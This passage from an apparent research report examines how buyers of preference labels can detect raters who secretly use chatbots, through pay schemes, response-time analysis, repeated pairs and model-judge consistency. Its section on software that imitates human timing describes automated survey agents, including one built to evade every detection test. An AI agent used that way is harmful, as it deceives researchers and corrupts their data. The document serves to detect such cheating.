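Researchers originally designed peer prediction to set pay, and a buyer might be tempted to use the conditioned score that way. Raters would then have a reason to look for strategies like the ones above. There is also a theoretical problem, because raters usually feel more or less strongly about a pair, but many forms let them report only A or B. Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, showed that for several well-known schemes, most of the stable outcomes that the original theory predicts disappear when people know more than they can report. Monroe did not analyze the conditioned version.

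Paying for accuracy or for plain agreement with others gets more expensive as AI assistants improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies workers who can submit an assistant's answer without checking it. As the assistant improves, checking makes less difference to a worker's results, so the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit. Under the simplest schemes, cutting the assistant's error rate from 10% to 1% raises the minimum pay about tenfold.

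Their solution is to include a small share of tasks on which the assistant is set to give a wrong answer, and to pay a bonus for correcting it. A buyer who doesn't control the rater's chatbot has to find tasks that chatbots already get wrong. For preference labels, the closest equivalent is a pair on which chatbots and most people are known to choose differently, such as the advertising pairs in the previous section.

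Gao and colleagues recommend sometimes sending a rater's work to a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and basing the rater's pay on agreement with that person. The rest of the time, the pay is fixed. They proved that this scheme needs fewer trusted evaluations than combining such evaluations with any of the peer prediction schemes their proof covers.

A checker could also improve the conditioned score by having supervised raters label some of the pairs and using only these trusted raters as peers. Model users could then no longer gain from agreeing with one another, even if they made up most of the pool.

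## Reading response times

Rating software can record the time between a pair appearing on the screen and the rater choosing a response. This time is separate evidence from the choice, so it can help detect model use even when a chatbot's choices look just like people's. Speed alone is weak evidence of whether a rater used a model, though reviewers already treat very quick work as a warning sign.

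### The reading floor

A checker can start by working out whether the rater had time to read the text. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English nonfiction at an average of 238 words per minute. A 50-word prompt and two 250-word responses make 550 words, so a full reading takes

550 / 238 = 2.3 minutes, or about 139 seconds

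Most adults read at 175 to 300 words per minute, according to the article *Does reading speed matter?*, so they would need 110 to 189 seconds to read 550 words. The article puts the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension at about 800 words per minute, measured in a laboratory where readers saw one word at a time. Even at that speed, 550 words take 41 seconds. Someone who chose after 20 seconds would have had to read 1,650 words per minute, so they can't have read everything.

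A rater who answers quickly may not have needed to read both responses in full. If response A is in the wrong language, for example, the rater can decide from its first line. A checker should therefore set a lenient minimum time, such as 41 seconds for this pair, and count how often a rater goes below it.

Even a rater whose response times often fall below the floor may not be using a model, because skimming and guessing are also fast. The contractor who told Cox about choosing at random had no reason to spend long on each pair. Suppose a pool has 850 honest and careful raters, 100 careless ones and 50 model users, who all label the same number of pairs. If 10% of the careful raters' labels, 70% of the careless raters' and 40% of the model users' fall below the floor, model users account for only about 11% of the fast labels.

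Poor, hasty work may even be evidence against the use of a modern chatbot. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from a thirteenth. The flagged responses were mostly so bad that the lead author, Andrew Gordon, attributed them to old-fashioned scripts. Real chatbots outperformed people on nearly every quality measure. Prolific has a financial interest in the result, and outside researchers can't examine its detector.

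### Model users can be fast or slow

In Xu and Malkin's survey, participants suspected of using a model took a median of 607 seconds to finish, compared with 372 for everyone else. Xu and Malkin had expected model users to finish sooner. The difference in times could be chance (p = 0.118). It could also reflect where participants came from, since 41 of the 46 suspects came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while three-quarters of all participants came from Prolific. Still, a rule that flags only fast workers would have missed many of these suspects.

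Students' times moved in the other direction. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare time spent on word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, and graph problems, which they have to work through on the screen. In unsupervised placement tests, time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it didn't fall in supervised tests.

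This is good evidence that chatbots changed how students worked as a group, but it would be hard to apply to one student. The relative fall was 26.9% when college students were studying rather than taking tests, but individual times commonly varied by a factor of 2.5 in either direction. If the logarithms of the times are normally distributed, a 26.9% fall gives an AUC of only about 0.59 for telling a recent attempt from an older one. The AUC for detecting actual chatbot users would be higher, because many recent students didn't use a chatbot.

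A rater who pastes a pair into a chatbot and reads a one-letter answer might need 30 seconds. One who reads the chatbot's explanation, or looks at a phone while waiting, could take longer than an honest rater. A rater paid by the hour also has no reason to hurry.

### Time against length

A better test is whether a rater's time increases with the length of the pair. An honest rater reading at 238 words per minute needs about 25 more seconds for every extra 100 words. Someone relaying a chatbot's answers needs almost no extra time, because pasting takes the same time at any length and the chatbot processes the text quickly.

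Suppose the total length of pairs has a standard deviation of 200 words, which should make an honest rater's reading time vary by about 50 seconds. Everything else, such as distractions and hard decisions, adds random variation of 60 seconds. To flag 1% of honest raters and catch 90% of those whose times don't change with length, the checker needs about

n = [(2.33 + 1.28) × 60 / 50]² = 19 labels

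The agreement test in the earlier example needed 62. This calculation assumes that honest raters read every word at the same speed, but a rater who reads only the opening lines of each response will also spend about the same time on long and short pairs.

Partial use is a bigger problem. A rater who reads at 238 words per minute but hands a random fifth of pairs to a chatbot takes, on average, about 20 more seconds for each additional 100 words. An honest rater who reads at 300 words per minute has the same average, so collecting more labels won't separate the two by this measure. A rater who uses the chatbot only on long pairs is easier to spot, because their times rise with length and then suddenly drop.

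### Time against closeness

People also tend to take longer when they like the two options almost equally. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence moment by moment. The running total starts at zero and drifts toward the response they prefer, with random fluctuations along the way. They choose when it reaches one of two barriers, one for each response. A weaker preference makes the total drift more slowly, so it usually takes longer to reach a barrier.

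Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the formulas for a simple version. Let r be how much more the person values the preferred response, and a the distance to each barrier, which is larger for more cautious people. Then

probability of choosing the preferred response = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

average deciding time = a × tanh(ar) / r

Here tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 toward 1. When r is zero, the average time is a². If a is one half, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model from the first section, so the same quantity predicts both the choice and the time.

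Writing p for the probability in the first formula, the two combine to give

deciding time / deciding time for a toss-up = 2(2p − 1) / ln(p / (1 − p))

The table assumes that a toss-up takes 40 seconds to decide, after 139 seconds of reading.

| Chance of choosing the preferred response | Deciding time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 seconds | 179 seconds |
| 73% | 37 seconds | 176 seconds |
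| 90% | 29 seconds | 168 seconds |
| 99% | 17 seconds | 156 seconds |

The model predicts that a near-certain choice takes only 23 seconds less than a toss-up, about the same reduction as removing 90 words. It also predicts that the deciding time for a toss-up varies between occasions, with a standard deviation of about 33 seconds. A checker therefore has to allow for length before looking at how close the choice is. Closeness may have a larger effect in practice, because raters can reread when they are torn. The model treats reading as a separate delay before deciding begins, although people judging text probably do some of both at once.

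An even split among other raters suggests that the two responses in a pair are close in quality. If a rater spends no longer on such pairs than on obvious ones of the same length, they may be relaying someone else's answers. This test can miss some assisted raters, because some chatbots also take longer on harder questions and keep the rater waiting.

### Response times in preference learning

Researchers have mostly used response times to train better reward models rather than to detect cheating. If someone would choose response A 99% of the time, another choice of A reveals little about how strongly they prefer it, but how long they took to choose may reveal more. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of reward models, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences. Adding response times makes the error grow much more slowly.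 Their method also outperformed one that used only choices in experiments on image preferences.

Two related studies also use the drift-diffusion model. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times in an algorithm that selects which pairs to show people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that response times can let a reward model adapt to a new person's tastes where choices alone can't.

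Results on real pairs of chatbot answers are less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues used response times in MultiPref to rank preferences by strength, comparing only pairs of similar length labeled by the same person. A reward model trained with these rankings predicted 72.4% of held-out choices, compared with 72.2% for one trained with random rankings. The recorded times also included the time raters spent judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately and justifying their choices. They suspect that this extra work hid the link between time and strength of preference. Until someone finds that link in cleaner data, its absence from a rater's times is poor evidence that the rater used a model.

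Their simulations show why a checker should first compare each rater's times with that rater's other times. The simulated drift-diffusion choices came from five groups that worked at very different speeds. Comparing times only within each group gave an accuracy of 77.7%. Pooling everyone's times reduced it to 69.9%, below the 76.3% from ignoring times altogether.

### Software that imitates human timing

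A rater can also have software do the whole job, including the clicking. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated survey respondent that waits a realistic reading time before answering, based on the education level of the invented person it answers as. The software passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. Software that times its answers to match the text could defeat both the reading floor and the length test.

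Later tests suggest that many automated respondents are slower than people. In *How to Detect AI-assisted Interviews in Online Surveys*, Martherus, Podkul and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, complete a survey 100 times. It took 6.6 minutes on average, while the researchers took about 2.5. The researchers were the only human comparison, and they presumably knew the questions well.

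Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, checked 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person. The best test flagged every commercial agent that ran on simple instructions and none of these people. It examined typing, so it can't help with labels entered by clicking.

An outside expert who knew all the tests then designed an agent that none of them detected. The agent took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. An upper time limit might have caught it, but would also have caught people who took a break. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who only consult a model, as a rater with a chatbot in another tab does.

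CloudResearch, which sells survey tools, lists reading speed relative to text complexity as one of its signals for detecting AI agents. But no one seems to have published an AUC for timing alone on preference labels.

### Innocent causes of odd times

| Cause | Effect on recorded times | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | A few very long times | Use medians and record idle time |
| Reading several pairs, then clicking through them | One long time followed by several short ones | Compare total time with total words |
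| Practice, or a prompt the rater has seen before | Times fall during a session | Count repeated text once and compare similar points in a session |
| A screen reader | Times follow listening speed | Use a separate baseline |
| Reading in a second language | Slower reading, and perhaps copying into a translator | Compare raters with similar language backgrounds |

Listening comprehension stays good at up to about 275 words per minute, according to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, so someone using a screen reader at that speed would need two minutes for the 550 words. Brysbaert found that older adults and people reading English as a second language read more slowly. Language can also mislead a checker in other ways. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a researcher named Litman describes finding that apparent bots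 were people abroad with limited English who were trying to earn money from surveys.

### What to record and compare

The timer should start when the full text appears and stop when the rater makes the choice, before any questions about strength or reasons. The software should also record how long the rater spends away from the page. Subtracting this time gives a better estimate of reading time, but the checker should keep the record, since time away includes any time the rater spends consulting a chatbot in another tab.

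*Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) describes a multiple-choice exam in which the researchers also counted text selections and right-clicks. They chose these measures after examining browser extensions that students use to cheat. None of these measures is conclusive. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who left the page at least once per written question. Their reported scores imply that this rule caught about 24 of the 46 suspects and also flagged 18 of the other 153 people.

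Some raters will leave no trace. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that assistants such as Gemini Live can read the screen without any copying. Missing records can also be a clue. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting, 13.7% of responses arrived without keystroke data, possibly because participants had tampered with the survey's code.

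For each rater, the checker can calculate the share of labels below the floor, the extra time per 100 words, and the difference in time between close and obvious pairs of similar length. The most useful comparison is with the same rater under supervision, much like the ALEKS comparison, because reading speed, language and screen readers then affect both sets of times. With plenty of unsupervised labels and the variation assumed earlier, about 20 supervised pairs would be enough to show that a rater's extra time per 100 words rose from zero to 25 seconds under supervision. That increase would not prove model use, since a rater who normally skims will probably read more carefully when watched.

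## Checking consistency with repeated and reordered pairs

A checker can also test whether a rater's choices are consistent. The rating software can show a pair again later, either unchanged or with the two responses swapped. It can also show three responses to one prompt, two at a time, and look for a cycle, in which the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These checks are good at exposing people who click without reading, but much less reliable for exposing people who use a chatbot, because some chatbots repeat their choices more often than people do and others don't.

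### What the checks should show

Suppose an honest rater makes the same choice 80% of the time when shown a pair again, and a rater who copies a consistent chatbot does so 92% of the time. The table compares these two with three other raters.

| Rater | Same choice, same order | Same choice, sides swapped | Cycles among three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Copies a steady chatbot | 92% | 92% | 4% |
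| Copies a chatbot that leans to one side | 99% | 81% | varies |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always clicks the left response | 100% | 0% | 25% |

Someone who always clicks left looks perfectly consistent if pairs are repeated in the same order, so at least some repeats should swap the sides. A rater may choose a different response after a swap because their opinion changed or because they favor one side. Repeating some pairs unchanged and others swapped separates the two causes, since only favoring a side makes choices match less often on swapped repeats than on unchanged ones.

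Honest people can also favor one position. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an old experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and no one mentioned position as a reason. The honest rater's 80% with the sides swapped is therefore probably too high.

The figures for cycles assume that a rater has a fixed ranking of the three responses and goes against it with probability e on each choice. Two showings of the same pair then produce different choices with probability 2e(1 − e). A cycle appears if the rater gets only the comparison between best and worst wrong, or gets both of the others wrong and that one right:

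probability of a cycle = e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

Cycles are therefore half as common as mismatched repeats. But a real person's ranking may not be fixed. A rater might prefer A to B for its warmth and B to C for its accuracy, then prefer C to A because C is much shorter.

### How often people repeat themselves

Few studies have directly measured how consistently people label preference pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 59% when the first preference was only slight and 74% otherwise. The form also offered "about the same", and a switch to that answer presumably counted as a change, so a form without ties might give a higher figure. With so few comparisons, the 68% could easily be off by 10 points in either direction.

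People seem more consistent over short gaps and on less personal questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had eight people rate, on a five-point scale, how similar two chatbot answers were. Each person saw three pairs again, with the sides reversed and at least 12 items in between. They repeated their exact rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and never moved by more than one point. Some may have remembered the pair.

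One person's scores for similar items also vary a lot in larger datasets. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, the two scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36%, although the items there were less alike.

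One PRISM rater scored the same exchange three times, "Hello" answered by "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and gave it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another that meant the same thing in different technical words.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many raters have no settled opinion to report, or form one on the spot from whatever they notice first. They point out that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that it varied with the wording and type of content, as evidence against the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention. Their evidence is about scores, which probably vary more than choices do. Someone who gives "Hi there!" 10 one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to a rude reply both times.

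### How often model judges repeat themselves

Model judges looked very steady in the largest recent test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 17 judges three to five times on each pair from MT-Bench, which contains general chat answers, and JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong.

| Judge | Runs matching its majority verdict, MT-Bench | Verdict changes when sides swap, MT-Bench | Verdict changes when sides swap, JudgeBench |
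|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.5% | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.5% | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Average of 17 judges | 96.9% | 9.9% | 17.3% |

If 96.9% of runs match the majority verdict, two runs will match each other on roughly 94% of pairs. The same estimate for JudgeBench is about 90%. But Norman and colleagues set the judges' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero and suppressed most of the reasoning that some models do before answering. A rater's chatbot probably uses neither setting.

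Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used the default temperature and got much less consistent results. Two small OpenAI models judged 29 deliberately close pairs 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that pair, so two runs would match on between 77% and 86% of pairs. The verdict never changed on about a third of the pairs, while on one pair 56% of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses, so some of the variation is probably an order effect.

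A rater who uses a model can therefore be more consistent than an honest rater, or about as consistent, depending on the chatbot, the pairs and the rater's habits. Yagubyan found that rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and a rater may also use a different chatbot the second time. A rater who keeps one long conversation open may get more consistent answers, because the chatbot can refer to its earlier ones.

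A consistent judge also isn't necessarily a good one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models each scored 300 answers three times. They repeated their scores exactly on 97% and 92% of the answers, but their agreement with human scores was limited.

### Order effects in model judges

Qwen 3 8B almost never changes its verdict when a pair is repeated in the same order, but it changes nearly one verdict in five on MT-Bench when the order is reversed. With 30 repeats in each order, a checker could use this gap to catch about half of the people who copied Qwen while flagging about 5% of honest raters. But raters are more likely to use a leading commercial chatbot, and order hardly affects the verdicts of the best ones in the table.

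Model judges may respond more to the order of the two responses when the responses are very alike, as they often are when a company compares two versions of its own chatbot. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on easy pairs, written by models of very different ability, and on hard pairs, written by a single model. Swapping the order changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict on 7% of easy pairs and 25% of hard ones, and GPT-5-Chat's on 14% and 44%. These figures include changes to and from a tie, and both models are now old.

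Feng and colleagues also report human figures of 15% on easy pairs and 33% on hard ones. The two orders went to different people, so these figures mostly measure how often two people disagree and are not a good baseline for honest annotators. One person seeing both orders would probably be more consistent.

Which position a model favors is hard to predict. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position both times on 794 pairs and the first position both times on only one. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second position, by 273 pairs to 27. But in Yagubyan's experiment, GPT-4o-mini favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A checker who wants to use a chatbot's position bias therefore has to measure it on the buyer's own pairs, which is easy once the reference judge has labeled them in both orders.

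If the software assigns the sides at random, a checker can also count how often a rater picks the first response, without repeating any pairs. GPT-5.4's position bias on MT-Bench was about 8 percentage points. Detecting a bias of that size would take more than 500 labels at the earlier standard of a 1% false flag rate and a 90% detection rate. The count is more useful for finding raters who pick the same side every time.

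### Cycles

Early work found many cycles in models' choices. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo produced more cycles when the responses were closer in quality, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, produced more than GPT-4 Turbo.

Feng and colleagues measured something similar by having judges compare six answers to each question, with each of the 15 possible pairs shown in both orders. They counted the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. On hard pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed about 4.1 changes per question. But reversing the order changed its verdict on an average of 3.75 of the 15 pairs, and each of those pairs needs at least one change, so contradictions between different pairs added only about 0.3. Human verdicts needed 6.5 changes, about 5 of them because of order, but they came from several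 people whose tastes may have differed.

Cycles also give little evidence for the number of choices they require. In the example from the table, 30 sets of three responses require 90 choices. Flagging raters with no cycles would catch 29% of those who copy the steady chatbot, along with 4% of honest raters. When responses are similar in quality, every rater's cycle rate moves toward the 25% expected from random clicking, so an honest rater who gets many close sets will look careless.

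### An example with 30 repeats

Repeated pairs work better with fewer labels. Suppose a checker shows each rater 30 pairs twice, and honest raters repeat their first choice 80% of the time while model users repeat it 92% of the time. Flagging anyone who repeats 28 or more choices would catch about 57% of model users and wrongly flag about 4% of honest raters. In a pool of 1,000 raters with 50 model users, that is about 28 model users and 42 honest raters.

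When an annotator uses a model, each repeated pair adds an average of 0.055 to the evidence, in the same units as the earlier section on likelihood ratios. An ordinary label in the agreement test added 0.10, and the buyer needed that label anyway, whereas each repeat requires an extra label.

The result is also sensitive to how consistent the raters and the chatbot are. An honest rater with firm opinions might match 90% of the time, and the test would flag 41% of such raters. If the chatbot gives the same answer on 86% of pairs instead of 92%, the test catches only 19% of model users, and at 80% it can't tell them apart from honest raters.

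Partial use can even reverse the difference. Suppose a rater consults the chatbot on a random fifth of showings, and the rater's own choices agree with the chatbot's on 65% of pairs. Sometimes the chatbot will make the choice the first time and the rater the second time, or the other way round. The rater's match rate is then

0.2² × 92% + 0.8² × 80% + 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 65% = 76%

This model user is less consistent than an honest rater and would probably pass. Someone who always gives the chatbot the hard pairs could become more consistent, because people change their minds most on those pairs.

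The same 30 repeats work much better for detecting random clickers. Flagging raters with 18 or fewer matches catches 90% of random clickers and wrongly flags 1% of honest raters. If the repeats swap the sides, this threshold also catches anyone who always clicks the same side.

### Self-consistency or an expert's opinion

Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, recommend repeats for monitoring raters, but their model of a bad rater is someone who guesses. A rater judges a share η of pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. A careful rater may still change their mind, which happens with probability δ/2, so the chance that two labels match is

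probability of a match = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

A rater who is always careful and matches 80% of the time has η = 1 and δ = 0.4.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated the lowest error rate that any such check could achieve, even if the expert knew exactly what share of people would prefer each response. On three of four preference datasets, telling careful raters from somewhat careless ones took about 100 to 500 expert labels per rater. The fourth dataset, from Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to pay experts for a few hundred checks per rater could hire them to do the labeling instead.

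Repeats avoid this expense and don't penalize unusual tastes. Liu and colleagues found that repeats outperformed the expert check over a wide range of sample sizes, even when careful raters sometimes changed their minds. They give no single number of repeats because the number needed depends on δ, but their formula can be used to calculate it for a particular case, such as telling a rater who is always careful from one who guesses on a fifth of pairs, with a 10% chance of error in each direction.

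| How often a careful rater repeats a choice | Repeats needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 22 |
| 95% | about 65 |
| 80% | about 320 |
| 68% | about 1,100 |

Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small. If careful raters really give a repeated pair the same label only 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, repeats lose their advantage for detecting mild carelessness. A shorter gap between showings would raise the match rate, but partly because raters would remember their earlier choice.

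Neither the expert check nor the repeat check is designed to detect model use. A rater who copies a good chatbot does well on the expert check, and also on the repeat check if the chatbot answers consistently. If careful people match 80% of the time, a model user who matches 92% of the time gets an η of 1.4, which would mean the rater is careful on 140% of pairs. A checker could treat such an impossible value as a warning, but this is the same test as flagging 28 matches out of 30 and has the same errors.

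### Carelessness, fatigue and who made the choice

Careless labeling is worth checking for because its effects are easy to miss later. Wu trained reward models on preference data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most buyers to notice. Yet for the smaller of two models, reversing about 16% halved the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses.

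Repeats can also reveal fatigue if the checker compares those shown early in a shift with those shown late. Detecting a drop in the match rate from 80% to 70% takes about 480 repeats of each kind, or roughly ten of each per rater in a pool of 50. The comparison shows whether shifts are too long, but not which raters are tired.

Wu's main experiment suggests that a checker could not find out who made a choice by showing raters one of their past labels and asking them to defend it. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and sometimes had to explain their choice. On four pairs, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers objected in only 9% of the 200 cases. One participant had chosen an answer linking the name "morning star" to Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as specific and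 accurate.

Some participants may have noticed the trick and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of it. Still, an honest rater will often defend a choice they never made, so the confidence or vagueness of an explanation is poor evidence of whether the rater or a chatbot made the choice.

Attention checks are also more likely to catch raters who aren't reading than raters who use a chatbot. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, some pairs contained the same response twice, and people gave these pairs the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. A rater who pasted such a pair into a chatbot would probably get the right answer too.

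A buyer should also be careful about removing raters for inconsistency. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. Flagging raters for being too consistent could shift the data the other way, toward more permissive judgments.

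## Telling model users from people who share the model's tastes

Some honest raters make the same choices as a chatbot without consulting one. The agreement test can easily misclassify these raters as model users, and the earlier estimates of how many labels the test needs did not account for them.

### Why some honest raters choose like a model

Developers train chatbots on human preferences, so many people share a chatbot's tastes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement between raters, points out that comparisons tend to favor assertive or rhetorically striking replies. A model trained on those comparisons will probably favor such replies too, and so agree more with raters who like them.

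A preference for longer responses can by itself greatly raise a rater's agreement with a reference judge. Suppose the judge picks the longer response in 70% of pairs. A rater who doesn't care about length, and shares none of the judge's other tastes, agrees with it half the time. A rater who picks the longer response in 90% of pairs agrees with it 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time, even if the two have nothing else in common. A shared liking for headings and bullet points would raise agreement in the same way.

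Expertise affects agreement with the judge most on pairs with a right answer. If the judge and a skilled rater are each right on 90% of these pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82%. A rater who is right on only 70% agrees with the judge on 66%. A cut-off at 80% agreement would flag the skilled rater and clear the weaker one. On pairs where the judge tends to miss an error, expertise lowers agreement because the expert sees the error.

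Raters who follow written instructions closely may also look more like models. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their political text tasks, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Most recent models also agreed more with people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. A buyer who improves the rubric should therefore expect honest raters to agree more with the judge, and the checker has to measure the normal rate of agreement again.

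How often a rater calls ties can also affect their agreement with the judge. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected expert judgments of visual appeal, some people never called a tie and one did so in about a quarter of comparisons. Two raters with the same tastes might have a clear preference on three quarters of pairs and agree with the judge on 80% of those. On the rest, one calls a tie and the other guesses. If the judge always picks a side, the first rater agrees with it on 60% of all pairs and the second on about 73%. The checker can remove most of this difference by leaving out pairs that either rater might call a tie, or by using a form that doesn't allow ties.

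People who read chatbot replies all day might come to like their style or grow tired of it, but no one appears to have measured the effect on preference labels.

### Why more labels don't remove the differences

Suppose honest raters agree with the judge on 65% of pairs on average, and the checker flags anyone who reaches 80%. If every honest rater had a true rate of exactly 65%, almost none would reach 80% over 200 labels. But if true rates vary from person to person, measured rates vary for two reasons:

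standard deviation of measured rates ≈ √(s² + h(1 − h) / n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rates, h is their average, and n is the number of labels per rater. The first term reflects real differences between people, and it stays the same as n grows, while the second reflects luck and shrinks.

If s is 7 percentage points and each rater gives 200 labels, measured rates have a standard deviation of about 7.8 points. The cut-off is then 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and about 2.7% of honest raters exceed it if the rates follow a bell curve. The table gives the false flag rate for other cases.

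| Labels per rater | No real differences | s = 7 points | s = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 200 | almost 0% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | 1.8% | 6.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1.6% | 6.7% |

If 50 of 1,000 raters use a model and each of those 50 agrees with the judge 85% of the time, the test would catch about 49 of them with 200 labels per rater. It would also flag about 25 honest raters if s is 7 points and about 73 if s is 10 points. In the second case, three out of five flagged raters would be honest.

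Raising the cut-off helps only if the differences are fairly small. When s is 7 points, a cut-off of about 83% holds the false flag rate at 1% and still catches about 78% of the model users. When s is 10 points, holding the rate at 1% requires a cut-off near 90%, which hardly any model users reach.

### How much honest raters differ

These false flag rates depend heavily on s, but there seems to be no published figure for how much honest raters differ in their agreement with a model judge. The closest evidence is in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the preferred answer to each pair (A, B or a tie) and each rater's reliability, meaning how often the rater gives that answer. On MultiPref, the dataset used to test the conditioned score, reliability averaged 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8.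 On HelpSteer2, reliability ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

If "most" means about 95% of raters, the MultiPref scores have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. With about 180 labels per rater, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3 or 4 points, so the real differences between raters would have a standard deviation of 6 or 7. If "most" means only two-thirds, the real differences are about twice as large. These scores measure agreement with an estimated human consensus, and agreement with a model judge could vary more or less from rater to rater. Still, based on these scores, 7 points seems a reasonable assumption and could well be too low.

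Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied continuously across raters in the PluriHarms data, with no clean division between good and bad raters. If agreement with a judge varies in the same way, a checker can't expect the scores to have a natural gap where a cut-off would be safe.

A checker needs to follow each person across many pairs to measure how much raters differ overall, because disagreement on individual pairs doesn't show this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset in which 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended requests, and they often split widely. Suppose that on each pair, 70% of people side with the judge. If a different 30% dissent each time, every rater agrees with the judge 70% of the time. If the same 30% always dissent, some raters always agree with the judge and the others never do.

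The paper is better known for arguing that different models write very similar replies. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this, partly because the original study had no human writing to compare with. The dispute doesn't affect the human labels.

Some datasets can't be used to estimate s. According to *MixDPO* (2026), Anthropic's HH dataset came from about 115 raters, but the public version doesn't record who gave which label. A checker could run a judge on it and measure the average rate of agreement with the labels, but not how that rate differs between raters.

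A buyer can estimate s by having honest raters work under supervision, measuring how much their agreement rates vary, and subtracting the variance due to chance. If the measured rates have a standard deviation of 8 points over 200 labels each, s is about √(64 − 11) = 7.3 points. A precise estimate needs many raters. An estimate of 7 points is compatible with a true value of about 5 to 11 if it comes from 20 raters, and about 6 to 8 if it comes from 100.

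### Can a model pass as one more rater?

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o mini could take a person's place in a group of raters without changing how well the group agreed. They measured agreement among people rating films or judging whether statements about COVID-19 were true, then replaced each person in turn with the model and measured it again.

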